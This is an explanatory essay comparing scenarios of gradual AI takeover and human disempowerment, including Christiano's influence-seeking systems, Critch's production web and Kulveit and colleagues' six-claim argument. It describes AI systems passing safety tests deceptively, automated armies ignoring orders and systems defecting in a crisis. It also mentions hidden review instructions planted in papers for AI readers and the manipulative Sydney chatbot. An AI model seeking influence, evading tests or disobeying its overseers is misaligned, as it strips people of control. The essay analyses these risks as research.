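Safety tests could increase the share of AI systems that seek influence. Suppose 1% of systems seek influence and behave perfectly during tests, while each round of tests wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest systems. After 50 rounds, about two-thirds of the remaining systems seek influence. A test helps only if it rejects these systems at a higher rate than honest ones.

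In normal times, influence-seeking AI systems gain most by being useful. This changes once people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover from a widespread failure. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then makes some automated systems fail, and the failures spread. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes next. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He thought it might look much like an ordinary accident in a complex system, except that it would leave people with powerful systems they could not remove. It could also happen quietly, if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

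One reader of *What failure looks like* complained that its wording led people to imagine a future without robot armies. If AI systems end up in control against people's wishes, they must also control most military power. The second part of *What failure looks like* therefore describes something close to an AI takeover, although the lead-up is slow and no single system has to plan it.

In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano gave two reasons why people could not simply take back work they had delegated to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees: they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them. Only the second reason requires disobedient AI. Hammer Co.'s owner already faced the first problem when nobody was left who could buy steel.

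### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch shifted attention from individual AI systems to the competition among their users. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a RAAP as a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, anyone can lead, and someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than persuading that person alone.

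His main example is a "production web" of automated companies, which he later developed with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It forms in stages:

1. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their entire job, including directing their staff.
2. Companies that adopt it work faster and more cheaply. Others copy them or fail. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
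3. Robots and software replace nearly all workers, many of whom get generous severance pay. Goods become cheaper, and life improves in almost every country.
4. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because people are slow to negotiate. Mining, construction, transport, energy and manufacturing companies can now supply everything they need among themselves.
5. Regulators lose track of what these companies do. Courts see low prices and find no harm to consumers. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones.
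6. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only keep them satisfied.
7. People realize that the companies are harming them, but depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Shutting the web down at the last stage could mean decades of hardship and perhaps famine, or a war with the companies.

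In one variation of Critch's story, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Neither change affects the outcome, because competition still rewards whoever works faster with fewer people. He therefore recommended reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer. The mechanism draws heavily on Alexander, whose self-contained economy and Moloch he cited as forerunners.

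Christiano objected that the companies in this story must be misaligned. An automated chief executive that did what its shareholders wanted would try as hard to secure their food and oxygen as to build factories, and it would warn the board of trouble. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might review its AI's decisions regularly at first, then stop because the reviews made the company slower than its rivals. The AI would be following instructions, but its decisions would drift from what the board would have chosen, and every board might wish that all of them had kept the reviews.

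Critch's scenario explains how boards lose oversight better than it explains why companies would let their own shareholders suffocate. A commons problem could produce that result, since each company causes only a small part of the damage. But by then the shareholders would have an overwhelming reason to agree on limits, and capable AI might help them negotiate. Critch's ending therefore requires either that companies have stopped obeying their owners or that the owners, remarkably, fail to reach an agreement.

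### Who is responsible

Rules aimed at careless or malicious people may not prevent a disaster that nobody in particular causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made this point in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), when they added structural risk to the two usual categories, accidents and misuse. A structural risk comes from the situation in which people act, and would stay much the same if one of them behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

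Their historical example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped start World War I even though the trains ran as intended, but historians still debate how much the timetables mattered. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles. A state that feared losing its missiles might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

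Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

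*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) points out that the categories overlap, and the Uber case was an accident with structural causes. Calling an accident structural can also excuse too much. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they chose to turn off the brake. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong.

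Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI through a series of questions about responsibility:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk of harm? | Type 3: worse than expected |
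| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, weaponization by a state. The production web belongs to Type 1, as does the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs from many companies interacted. An email assistant that makes users anxious because anxious people accept more of its suggestions belongs to Type 3, since one company built it and meant well.

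This order of questions helps in choosing a remedy. The company behind the email assistant can ask users how they feel and change the product. No single company can fix the production web, so Critch and Russell want an institution to watch how automated companies interact worldwide and check whether people can still shut them down. But a single harm can fit more than one type. If one supplier sold most of the management software in the production web and knew the dangers, Type 4 would better describe that supplier's role.

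### Many small harms and one blackout

Each of the earlier scenarios has one main mechanism, whereas Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) combines many harms that researchers usually study separately from threats to humanity's survival. Her "accumulative hypothesis" is that AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event brings an unrecoverable collapse. She contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, which one superintelligent system causes abruptly. Her approach comes from systems analysis, the study of how changes spread and feed back through connected parts, and it resembles the accounts of cascades among banks.

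She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens closely, and hackers get into homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash, and riots begin. People have learned to distrust what they see and hear, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

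For the argument to hold, the harms have to weaken people's ability to make repairs, or be too large for them to keep up with. Suppose society can at first survive a shock of size 100, and AI reduces this by 5 a year. If nobody repairs anything, a blackout of size 60 becomes fatal after nine years. If people repair a tenth of the accumulated damage each year, it becomes fatal after 16. If they repair a fifth, the damage never exceeds 25, and society can always survive the blackout.

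*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse and that society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. She does allow for temporary recoveries, but expects society to become less able to correct itself as the damage builds. In her scenario, this is plausible when the damage is distrust, which hinders any joint response, but less plausible when it is job losses, since unemployed people have time and reason to protest.

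Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the spread of Covid-19. The pandemic showed how quickly trouble can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Her work has influenced how others classify risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) places systemic risks beside misuse and misalignment, and divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones.

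### How the scenarios end

| Scenario | Older idea | End state | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Competition without control | An economy that serves nobody | Partly |
| Christiano, part one | Goodhart's law | People's values count for little | Yes |
| Christiano, part two | Selection and cascades | Rule by systems that seek influence | Yes |
| Critch | Competition and commons problems | An economy indifferent to people, then extinction | Disputed |
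| Kasirzadeh | Cascades | Collapse | No |

Better alignment would help most against Christiano's two scenarios, because both begin with AI that doesn't try to do what its users want. It would help much less against Kasirzadeh's, in which criminals, governments and employers cause much of the harm with AI that obeys them. Whether it would help against Alexander's depends on whose intentions count, because a company that pollutes a river to raise its profits may be doing just what its owner asked.

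The end states also differ in that Kasirzadeh's collapse requires systems fragile enough for a cyberattack to bring them down together, while Critch's requires systems so robust that nobody can turn them off. A measure that reduces one danger can therefore increase the other. For example, power stations that restart themselves after an attack would make a long blackout less likely but would also make it harder to shut down a production web. It would help in both cases if trained people could run power stations by hand.

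## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud combined many of these ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at the machine-learning conference ICML that July. Their scenario requires only that AI become a more competitive choice than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. It could happen without a final shock like Kasirzadeh's blackout, and without AI systems working together to seize power.

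### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side through explicit influence, such as votes and purchases, and through implicit influence, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
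4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of societal alignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive. This loss would be permanent.

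The claim that these systems mostly serve people allows for terrible exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that property can be seized, rights revoked, and people driven to genocide by ideologies. But on most days, shops in most countries sell food that people like, and governments keep the water running.

The reason is harder to establish. Rich countries now spend far more on children with severe learning disabilities than they did a century ago, although few employers will ever need these children, so compassion matters as well as usefulness. But the children's parents and the strangers who sympathize with them work and vote, so this case is a poor guide to a society where hardly anyone has influence.

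People's explicit influence depends on their implicit influence, so automation can weaken it without taking away anyone's vote. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the shop needs the boycotters' money. An election result has force only if officials, police and soldiers, all of them human so far, act on it.

People may also start to lose influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient, they may win even when their work expresses different values than the work of people without AI.

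There is already some evidence that a bad incentive can have more effect when software does the work than when people do. A health insurer saves money by refusing a claim, but a doctor who reads every file can refuse only so many. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes a claim. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payments for routine tests.

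### The economy

People influence the economy mainly as workers and customers. According to figures Kulveit and colleagues used in late 2024, American workers received about 60% of national income, and consumer spending made up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore had to attract workers and satisfy customers.

Competition pushes firms to delegate, as it pushed Hammer Co. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but the workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think workers may lose this option because AI could learn the new jobs too.

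*Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that people will stop investing in skills that AI seems about to make worthless, which could speed up the change. Even a mistaken prediction can partly come true if people act on it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals kept training them and still struggle to hire enough. If medical schools had taken his advice, the shortage would now be much worse, and hospitals might have had to rely on software whether or not it was good enough.

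Economists have a standard argument that some work will always remain for people. Even if AI is better at everything, people can specialize in whatever they are least bad at, which leaves AI free for the rest. David Duvenaud accepted this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, but thought that firms might still not want to deal with slow and unreliable humans. If an hour of someone's work is worth $2 and it costs $3 to explain the task and check the result, a firm will not hire that person even if they work for free.

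In relative economic disempowerment, people live well but account for a shrinking part of the economy, so their preferences matter less to producers. Duvenaud thinks this could be pleasant for a long time, because most goods and services would become cheaper. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown enough to make land or energy scarce and people have to outbid machines for it.

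Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on land, food and energy. Its income grows by 3% a year, while the economy and the prices of these necessities both grow by 10%.

| Years | Household income | Cost of necessities | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 116 | 32 | 84 |
| 15 | 156 | 84 | 72 |
| 20 | 181 | 135 | 46 |
| 24 | 203 | 197 | 6 |

After 15 years, the household's share of the economy has fallen by almost two-thirds, but the household may feel richer than ever because AI has made the goods it buys with its leftover money much cheaper. In the 25th year, it can no longer afford the necessities, so its disempowerment is now absolute as well as relative.

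The result depends on the household's income lagging behind the economy. A family that owned land or shares in AI companies might keep up. Duvenaud doubts that ownership is reliable protection. He points to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He thinks it ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

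The example is a good precedent for relative disempowerment but a poor one for absolute disempowerment. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, and many of them earned a great deal from coal mines and city land. They lost ground over a century, but most remained comfortable. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive story of how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth.

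### Culture

AI can produce ideas, carry them from one person to another, and be their audience. A printing press, by contrast, can copy a book but can't write one or discuss it with a reader. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) similarly distinguishes between AI systems that produce culture, those that select what people see, and those that take part in conversations as companions, therapists or teachers.

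People have already begun to write for AI readers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI systems, such as to give only a positive review. The researchers had apparently guessed that some reviewers would have AI read the papers for them.

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of Sydney to show how AI could carry a cultural pattern. Sydney was a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in February 2023, when it told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Nobody had designed this behaviour. Articles and posts about Sydney then spread across the internet, where developers collect training data. Researchers later found that they could easily get other companies' models to imitate Sydney.

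People were mostly responsible for spreading this pattern, although Sahoo describes it as spreading through AI training rather than through people. Users provoked Sydney because they found it entertaining, journalists wrote about it, and researchers asked later models to imitate it. Microsoft also reduced the problem within days by limiting the length of conversations. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but in 2023 this still depended on people taking an interest in it.

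In the relative form of cultural disempowerment, people may have more good films, music and company than ever but little influence on how culture changes. In the absolute form, cultural attitudes become hostile to human survival. Duvenaud imagines a small community living in luxury on an acre of land. The rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds that it considers more deserving.

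Sahoo regards culture as the most dangerous of the three systems, because people know when they lose a job, but a change in their culture may change what they want. This could well happen, but it makes the claim difficult to test. If contentment is treated as a sign that AI has captured people's values, and discontent as a sign that it is harming them, neither can be evidence against the theory. A better test would be whether people still endorse their new preferences after learning how they acquired them.

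### The state

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and keep order. Evidence from oil states suggests that governments that do not need their citizens' money are somewhat less democratic. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this to governments that depend on taxing AI, and proposes a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. But it overstates the parallel by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's oil income helped pay for an enormous fall in child deaths.

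Human soldiers and police can refuse an order. In August 1991, hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the special forces refused to attack, and the coup collapsed in three days. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government used other officers to carry out the massacre. A government doesn't need every soldier to obey, but it has to worry about refusals as long as it needs human soldiers. Automating its forces would remove nearly all of that worry.

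Lawmaking may change more quietly. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. This was harmless, since the councillors could read and understand the text. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, in which politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People would remain sovereign in name, but few could tell whether the state was doing what they had voted for.

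In the relative form of political disempowerment, the state might provide excellent hospitals and safe streets. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes it as a "techno-bureaucratic" state that is effective but has no mechanism for democratic participation. In the absolute form, officials or their AI systems come to treat human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk, and people cannot protect their property or freedom.

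Duvenaud thinks that having time to protest, and AI to help them organize, could make things worse for the unemployed instead of giving them more political power. Governments tolerate roadblocks today partly because most protesters soon have to return to work. If 30% or 40% of the population could protest every day, he expects governments, which would no longer need people to move freely to their jobs, to restrict civil liberties. But protests that large might also win major concessions. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether the government can suppress the protests without human help.

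### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can together weaken people's influence. Firms that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying governments and shaping public opinion. A friendlier government then permits more automation, which brings in more money. In August 2025, for example, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

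Links between systems can also protect people. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on the studios' use of AI. Public sympathy helped them defend their economic position, but they succeeded largely because the studios still needed writers.

A small model shows how much the strength of the links matters. Suppose people directly lose 10% of their influence in each of three systems, and each system passes a share b of its total loss to each of the other two. If L is the final percentage loss in each system, then L = 10 + 2bL, so L = 10/(1 − 2b).

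| Share passed to each other system | Final loss in each |
|---|---|
| −25% (the systems compensate for one another) | 7% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 45% | 100% |

A direct loss of 10% can therefore stay small or grow into a complete loss. Kulveit and colleagues show that some links make the loss worse, but they don't estimate how strong these links are or compare them with the links that reduce it. Their fifth claim is plausible as a warning, but nobody can use it to predict a collapse without those estimates.

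Efforts to protect people in one system can also shift the burden to another. If wages disappear, the obvious answer is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Suppose someone earns 3,000 a month and gets 500 from the state. After automation, she earns 500 and gets 3,500. Her income has risen from 3,500 to 4,000, but halving the state's payments would now cut it by 44%, compared with 7% before. The state also depends less on her work and taxes than it used to, so it has less to lose by making the cut.

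Duvenaud adds that a fixed budget for such payments would turn citizens into rivals, "like a bunch of baby birds", because one group could gain only if another lost. Groups might then try to silence one another or argue that other ways of life deserve less. He acknowledges that people would have a reason to cooperate if they could persuade the state to increase the whole budget.

Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by half, to $1,022, because falling oil prices had created a budget deficit. The state's highest court ruled that he could. The cut made him very unpopular, and he gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, but politicians have since usually paid less than the original formula requires. Alaskans still had influence as voters, though not enough to get the old payments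 back, and most of them had wages to live on.

### The missing floor

Every institution in the older theories needed people who were alive and able to work, which limited how badly it could treat them. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The party officials Michels described could ignore their members, for example, but the party would have died if everyone had left.

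Soviet Russia came close to this limit in 1921. During the civil war, the government had seized grain from peasants, who responded by planting less. Hungry workers left the cities, and Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its population. In March, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base revolted. The government crushed the revolt but stopped seizing grain and let peasants sell what they had left after paying a tax. It needed the peasants' food, the workers' labour and the navy's obedience. The change came too late to prevent a famine that killed about five million people.

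So people did have some protection, but extremely little. It preserved the state's supply of workers and soldiers more than it protected any particular person. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove even that. With automated farms, factories and warships, a government could have gone on as before without them.

A culture also needs living people to sustain it, as the decline of the Shakers showed, but AI systems could go on spreading a belief that left no human followers alive. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument but agrees that the need for productive, living people has limited how culture could evolve, and that this limit would no longer apply if AI made human labour obsolete.

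The loss of the floor makes absolute disempowerment possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want it. A rich society could support people it doesn't need, as families support elderly relatives. The other claims have to show that whoever controls resources would stop supporting those people, and they are less convincing on this than on the loss of bargaining power.

### Older ideas and new ones

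The table compares each claim with the older theory that most resembles it, whether or not Kulveit and colleagues took the idea from there.

| Claim | Closest older theory | What is new | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems mostly serve people | State dependence | One account of economies, states and cultures | Observed, with many exceptions |
| They do so because people steer them and because they need people | State dependence | Culture needs people too | Inferred from history |
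| Less need for people means less influence | Rentier states; commons problems and selection explain why firms and states replace people anyway | The need could fall in all three systems at once | Inferred from oil states; conditional on AI that can do nearly every job |
| AI pursues bad incentives harder | Organizational drift, especially Goodhart's and Campbell's work on measures | Fewer employees who could object | Observed in some cases |
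| Losses spread between systems | Systemic risk | People lose influence while the systems keep working | Some links observed; their strength unknown |
| The loss becomes permanent | Lock-in and lost skills | No floor | Conditional on AI that can do nearly every job |

The argument depends on AI being able to do nearly every job, but hospitals, armies and building sites still need people. The 1978 strike by Iran's oil workers suggests that this condition has to hold almost completely. If AI could do 95% of all work, the people who did the rest might have enormous bargaining power, though they might use it only for themselves, as a well-paid guild could.

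By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to reverse it. The loss of the floor removes one way, because the system would no longer collapse when people suffered. Others may remain, such as a law that people passed while they still had influence and that AI systems continued to obey. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, but this is his personal estimate and doesn't follow from the six claims.

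### The comparison with Indigenous peoples

To illustrate relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of Indigenous cultures today, some of which flourish but have little influence on global culture. The comparison is useful because these peoples' histories include both a loss of influence and a partial recovery.

Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how Native nations lost influence in the Great Lakes region of North America. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the French and later the British needed Native nations as fur trade partners and military allies. Governors gave them presents, helped settle their disputes and often followed their customs. After the War of 1812, the nations no longer had a rival power to ally with, and the United States wanted their land more than their furs or their help.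 In 1830 Congress passed a law to move Native nations west of the Mississippi. This fits the claim that people lose influence when others stop needing them, and shows how quickly a relative loss can become an absolute one when the stronger side wants the land.

The Sámi of Norway are evidence that people can regain influence without becoming more useful. For about a century, the state tried to make them give up their language. Around 1980, Sámi activists protested against a dam at Alta and went on hunger strike outside parliament. The dam was built anyway, but the protests led to an elected Sámi parliament in 1989. In 2021, Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. The turbines kept running, and in 2023 and 2024 the herders reached settlements that gave them money, additional grazing land and a say over the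 wind farms' future.

Even a people that has recovered some influence may live less well than its neighbours. Indigenous Australians, for example, die about eight years earlier on average than other Australians. Much of this gap results from past dispossession, so it doesn't show that relative disempowerment always harms people. But it is a reason to doubt that people can lose most of their influence and expect to keep flourishing.

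The Sámi also appealed to judges, journalists and voters from the majority population who could put themselves in the herders' place. Humanity as a whole might lack such help. If people everywhere lost their influence to automated institutions, they would have no other human majority to appeal to, and would have to persuade the AI systems themselves or the few people those systems still obeyed.

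## Whether people stay in charge if AI does what it is told

Kulveit and colleagues argue that everyone could lose influence even to aligned AI that does as it is told. The main objection is that if AI systems kept obeying a few people, those people would still have control, so humanity as a whole would not have lost it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, made this objection at length in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of Kulveit and colleagues' argument lead to one of two more familiar dangers: misaligned AI, or a small group of people with power over everyone else.

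### Davidson's case

Davidson first argues that people would still receive the economy's income once AI does all the work. Wages would disappear, but people would still own the land, factories and data centres. Owners could let AI systems invest the income for them without slowing the systems down by checking each decision. If AI systems did earn wages, firms could cheaply make more of them, which might push their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stayed higher, governments could tax it at more than 50%.

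Davidson's view of culture follows from this. AI might produce nearly everything people read and watch, but people would have the money, so they would decide what sells. Some would choose things that harmed them. He expects these people to lose status, while others copy those who are visibly flourishing. He admits that this doesn't prove culture will keep serving people's interests.

He accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too. They could ask a truthful AI adviser where their policies were leading, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. So his rough guess, after a couple of days' work, is that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

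Kulveit and colleagues' argument fits best if AI is slightly misaligned, meaning it doesn't seek power but serves people badly in ways they can't easily check. Davidson doubts that this situation would last, because developers could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research. These AIs would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Companies stop offering truthful assistants because customers prefer flattering ones and because the truthful ones make the companies look bad. More and more people come to regard AI systems as humanity's rightful successors. Leaders distrust one another too much to make a deal, and they feel little urgency because none of them expects to die. Davidson found this scenario more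 convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because almost everyone in power would have to go without honest advice that they could have had.

### Owners who fall behind

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the first step of this case in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). Like Duvenaud, he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, and he gives several reasons why the aristocrats lost their position despite owning most of the capital.

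The kind of capital that mattered changed from farmland to factories, and landowners were often slow to invest in factories. They could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. Investors still have this problem. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out to Davidson that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic.

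Landowners also could not claim all the gains made on their land. They knew what a field would yield and set the rent accordingly, but they couldn't tell how much a factory there would earn, so the industrialist kept the extra profit and reinvested it. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital in the same way. He adds that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, as Berle and Means also argued, and that AI managers would know even more.

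Even small losses add up. If owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, which Millidge considers closer to the historical record, they have about 6% left after four rounds.

But industrialists worked for themselves. One reader replied that strongly aligned AI would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the loyal service of the same share of industrialists and workers. What leaked away from the owners would then flow back to them. Millidge's argument therefore depends on AI agents that keep what they earn. He sees little commercial reason to build such agents, but expects research, malice or a slow increase in autonomy to produce them eventually.

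### What 1% can grow into

Suppose that self-directed entities, such as AI-run companies that answer to nobody, own 1% of all wealth. They earn a return of 10% a year and reinvest all of it. People own the other 99% and earn the same return, but they spend 3 percentage points of it, so their wealth grows by 7% a year. The entities' wealth equals people's wealth after ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.07) years, or about 166.

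| Change to the example | Years until the entities own half |
|---|---|
| None | 166 |
| People consume 1 point | 503 |
| People consume 5 points | 99 |
| The entities start with 10% | 79 |
| The entities earn 15% | 64 |
| The entities start with nothing and nothing leaks to them | Never |
| Governments take 30% of the entities' returns | Never: their share stays at 1% |
| The owners of a tenth of people's wealth reinvest everything | Never: their share levels off at about 9% |

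The tax stops the shift because it cuts the entities' growth from 10% to 7%, the same rate as the other side's. At a tax rate of 50%, the lowest Davidson has in mind, the entities' share would halve about every 37 years.

To conclude that people keep most of the wealth, Davidson has to assume that AI systems never own much, that enough people save, or that governments are willing to tax. To conclude otherwise, Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that some wealth escapes human ownership, that people keep consuming more of their returns than the entities that own this wealth do, and that governments never tax those entities at a rate many workers already pay. The last assumption looks weak while the entities own 1% of the economy, but it becomes more plausible if they come to own a large part of it, because they could then threaten to move elsewhere or spend heavily on lobbying.

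The savers in the last row of the table keep pace with the entities indefinitely and end up with about 91% of all wealth, while everyone else's share shrinks towards zero. Saving can therefore keep wealth in human hands and still produce the concentration that Davidson expects. Christiano had earlier described a similar case, which a reader quoted in a discussion with Kulveit and colleagues. In it, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends its whole share on gaining long-term influence, while people spend a tenth of theirs, and the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence. Christiano considered this a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing savers.

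Returns may also differ among people. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarizes the argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, earn the same return and therefore keep the same share of wealth forever. For shares to stay the same, everyone must also consume the same fraction of their wealth, which someone with $10,000 can hardly do if the others are billionaires. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) drops the assumption of equal returns. It builds on a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation widens a gap in returns and random growth in fortunes determines how unequal wealth becomes at the top.

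Other recent models also predict a concentration of economic power. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI replaces all human labour, and households receive AI labour according to their wealth when AI arrives. In one version, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour, while in others small differences in wealth lead to large differences in AI labour. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) assumes that output no longer depends on human labour, so wages fall to zero and economic power passes to the owners of capital. It also predicts that demand will collapse unless people get another income, but owners could prevent the collapse by spending or investing what they earn.

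*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) makes the outcome depend on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, and considers progressive taxes as a way to limit concentration. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) calls for research on cooperative ownership as well as redistribution. This work supports Davidson's expectation that a few people would own most of the wealth. It is weaker evidence that people as a whole would keep control, because the models mostly assume that humans own the capital and don't test whether those owners can still direct it.

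### Whose instructions AI would follow

Ownership gives people influence only if somebody enforces it. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's finding that the very rich in modern democracies rely on the state to protect their property instead of defending it themselves. Kulveit told Davidson that people without wages would depend on this protection even more. Davidson replied that property already depends on it completely. But as a co-author answered, someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

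Kulveit also expects AI to serve mainly the firms and ministries that deploy it, and he thinks these institutions serve people less than they seem to. Even chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time doing what their organizations require. If a government's AI were loyal to the state in general, officials might only approve its decisions, and nobody would really be in charge. If it were loyal to the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

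Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that they were losing power and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. Kulveit thinks his own argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson considered this kind of AI and was still much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so the two disagree about more than the meaning of alignment.

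They disagree about culture for a similar reason. Kulveit objected that consumers' preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces culture can change what people want to buy. His example was anonymous accounts that influence political debate in the United States and are run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. But the owners might be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks, and have little interest in how the content affects its audience.

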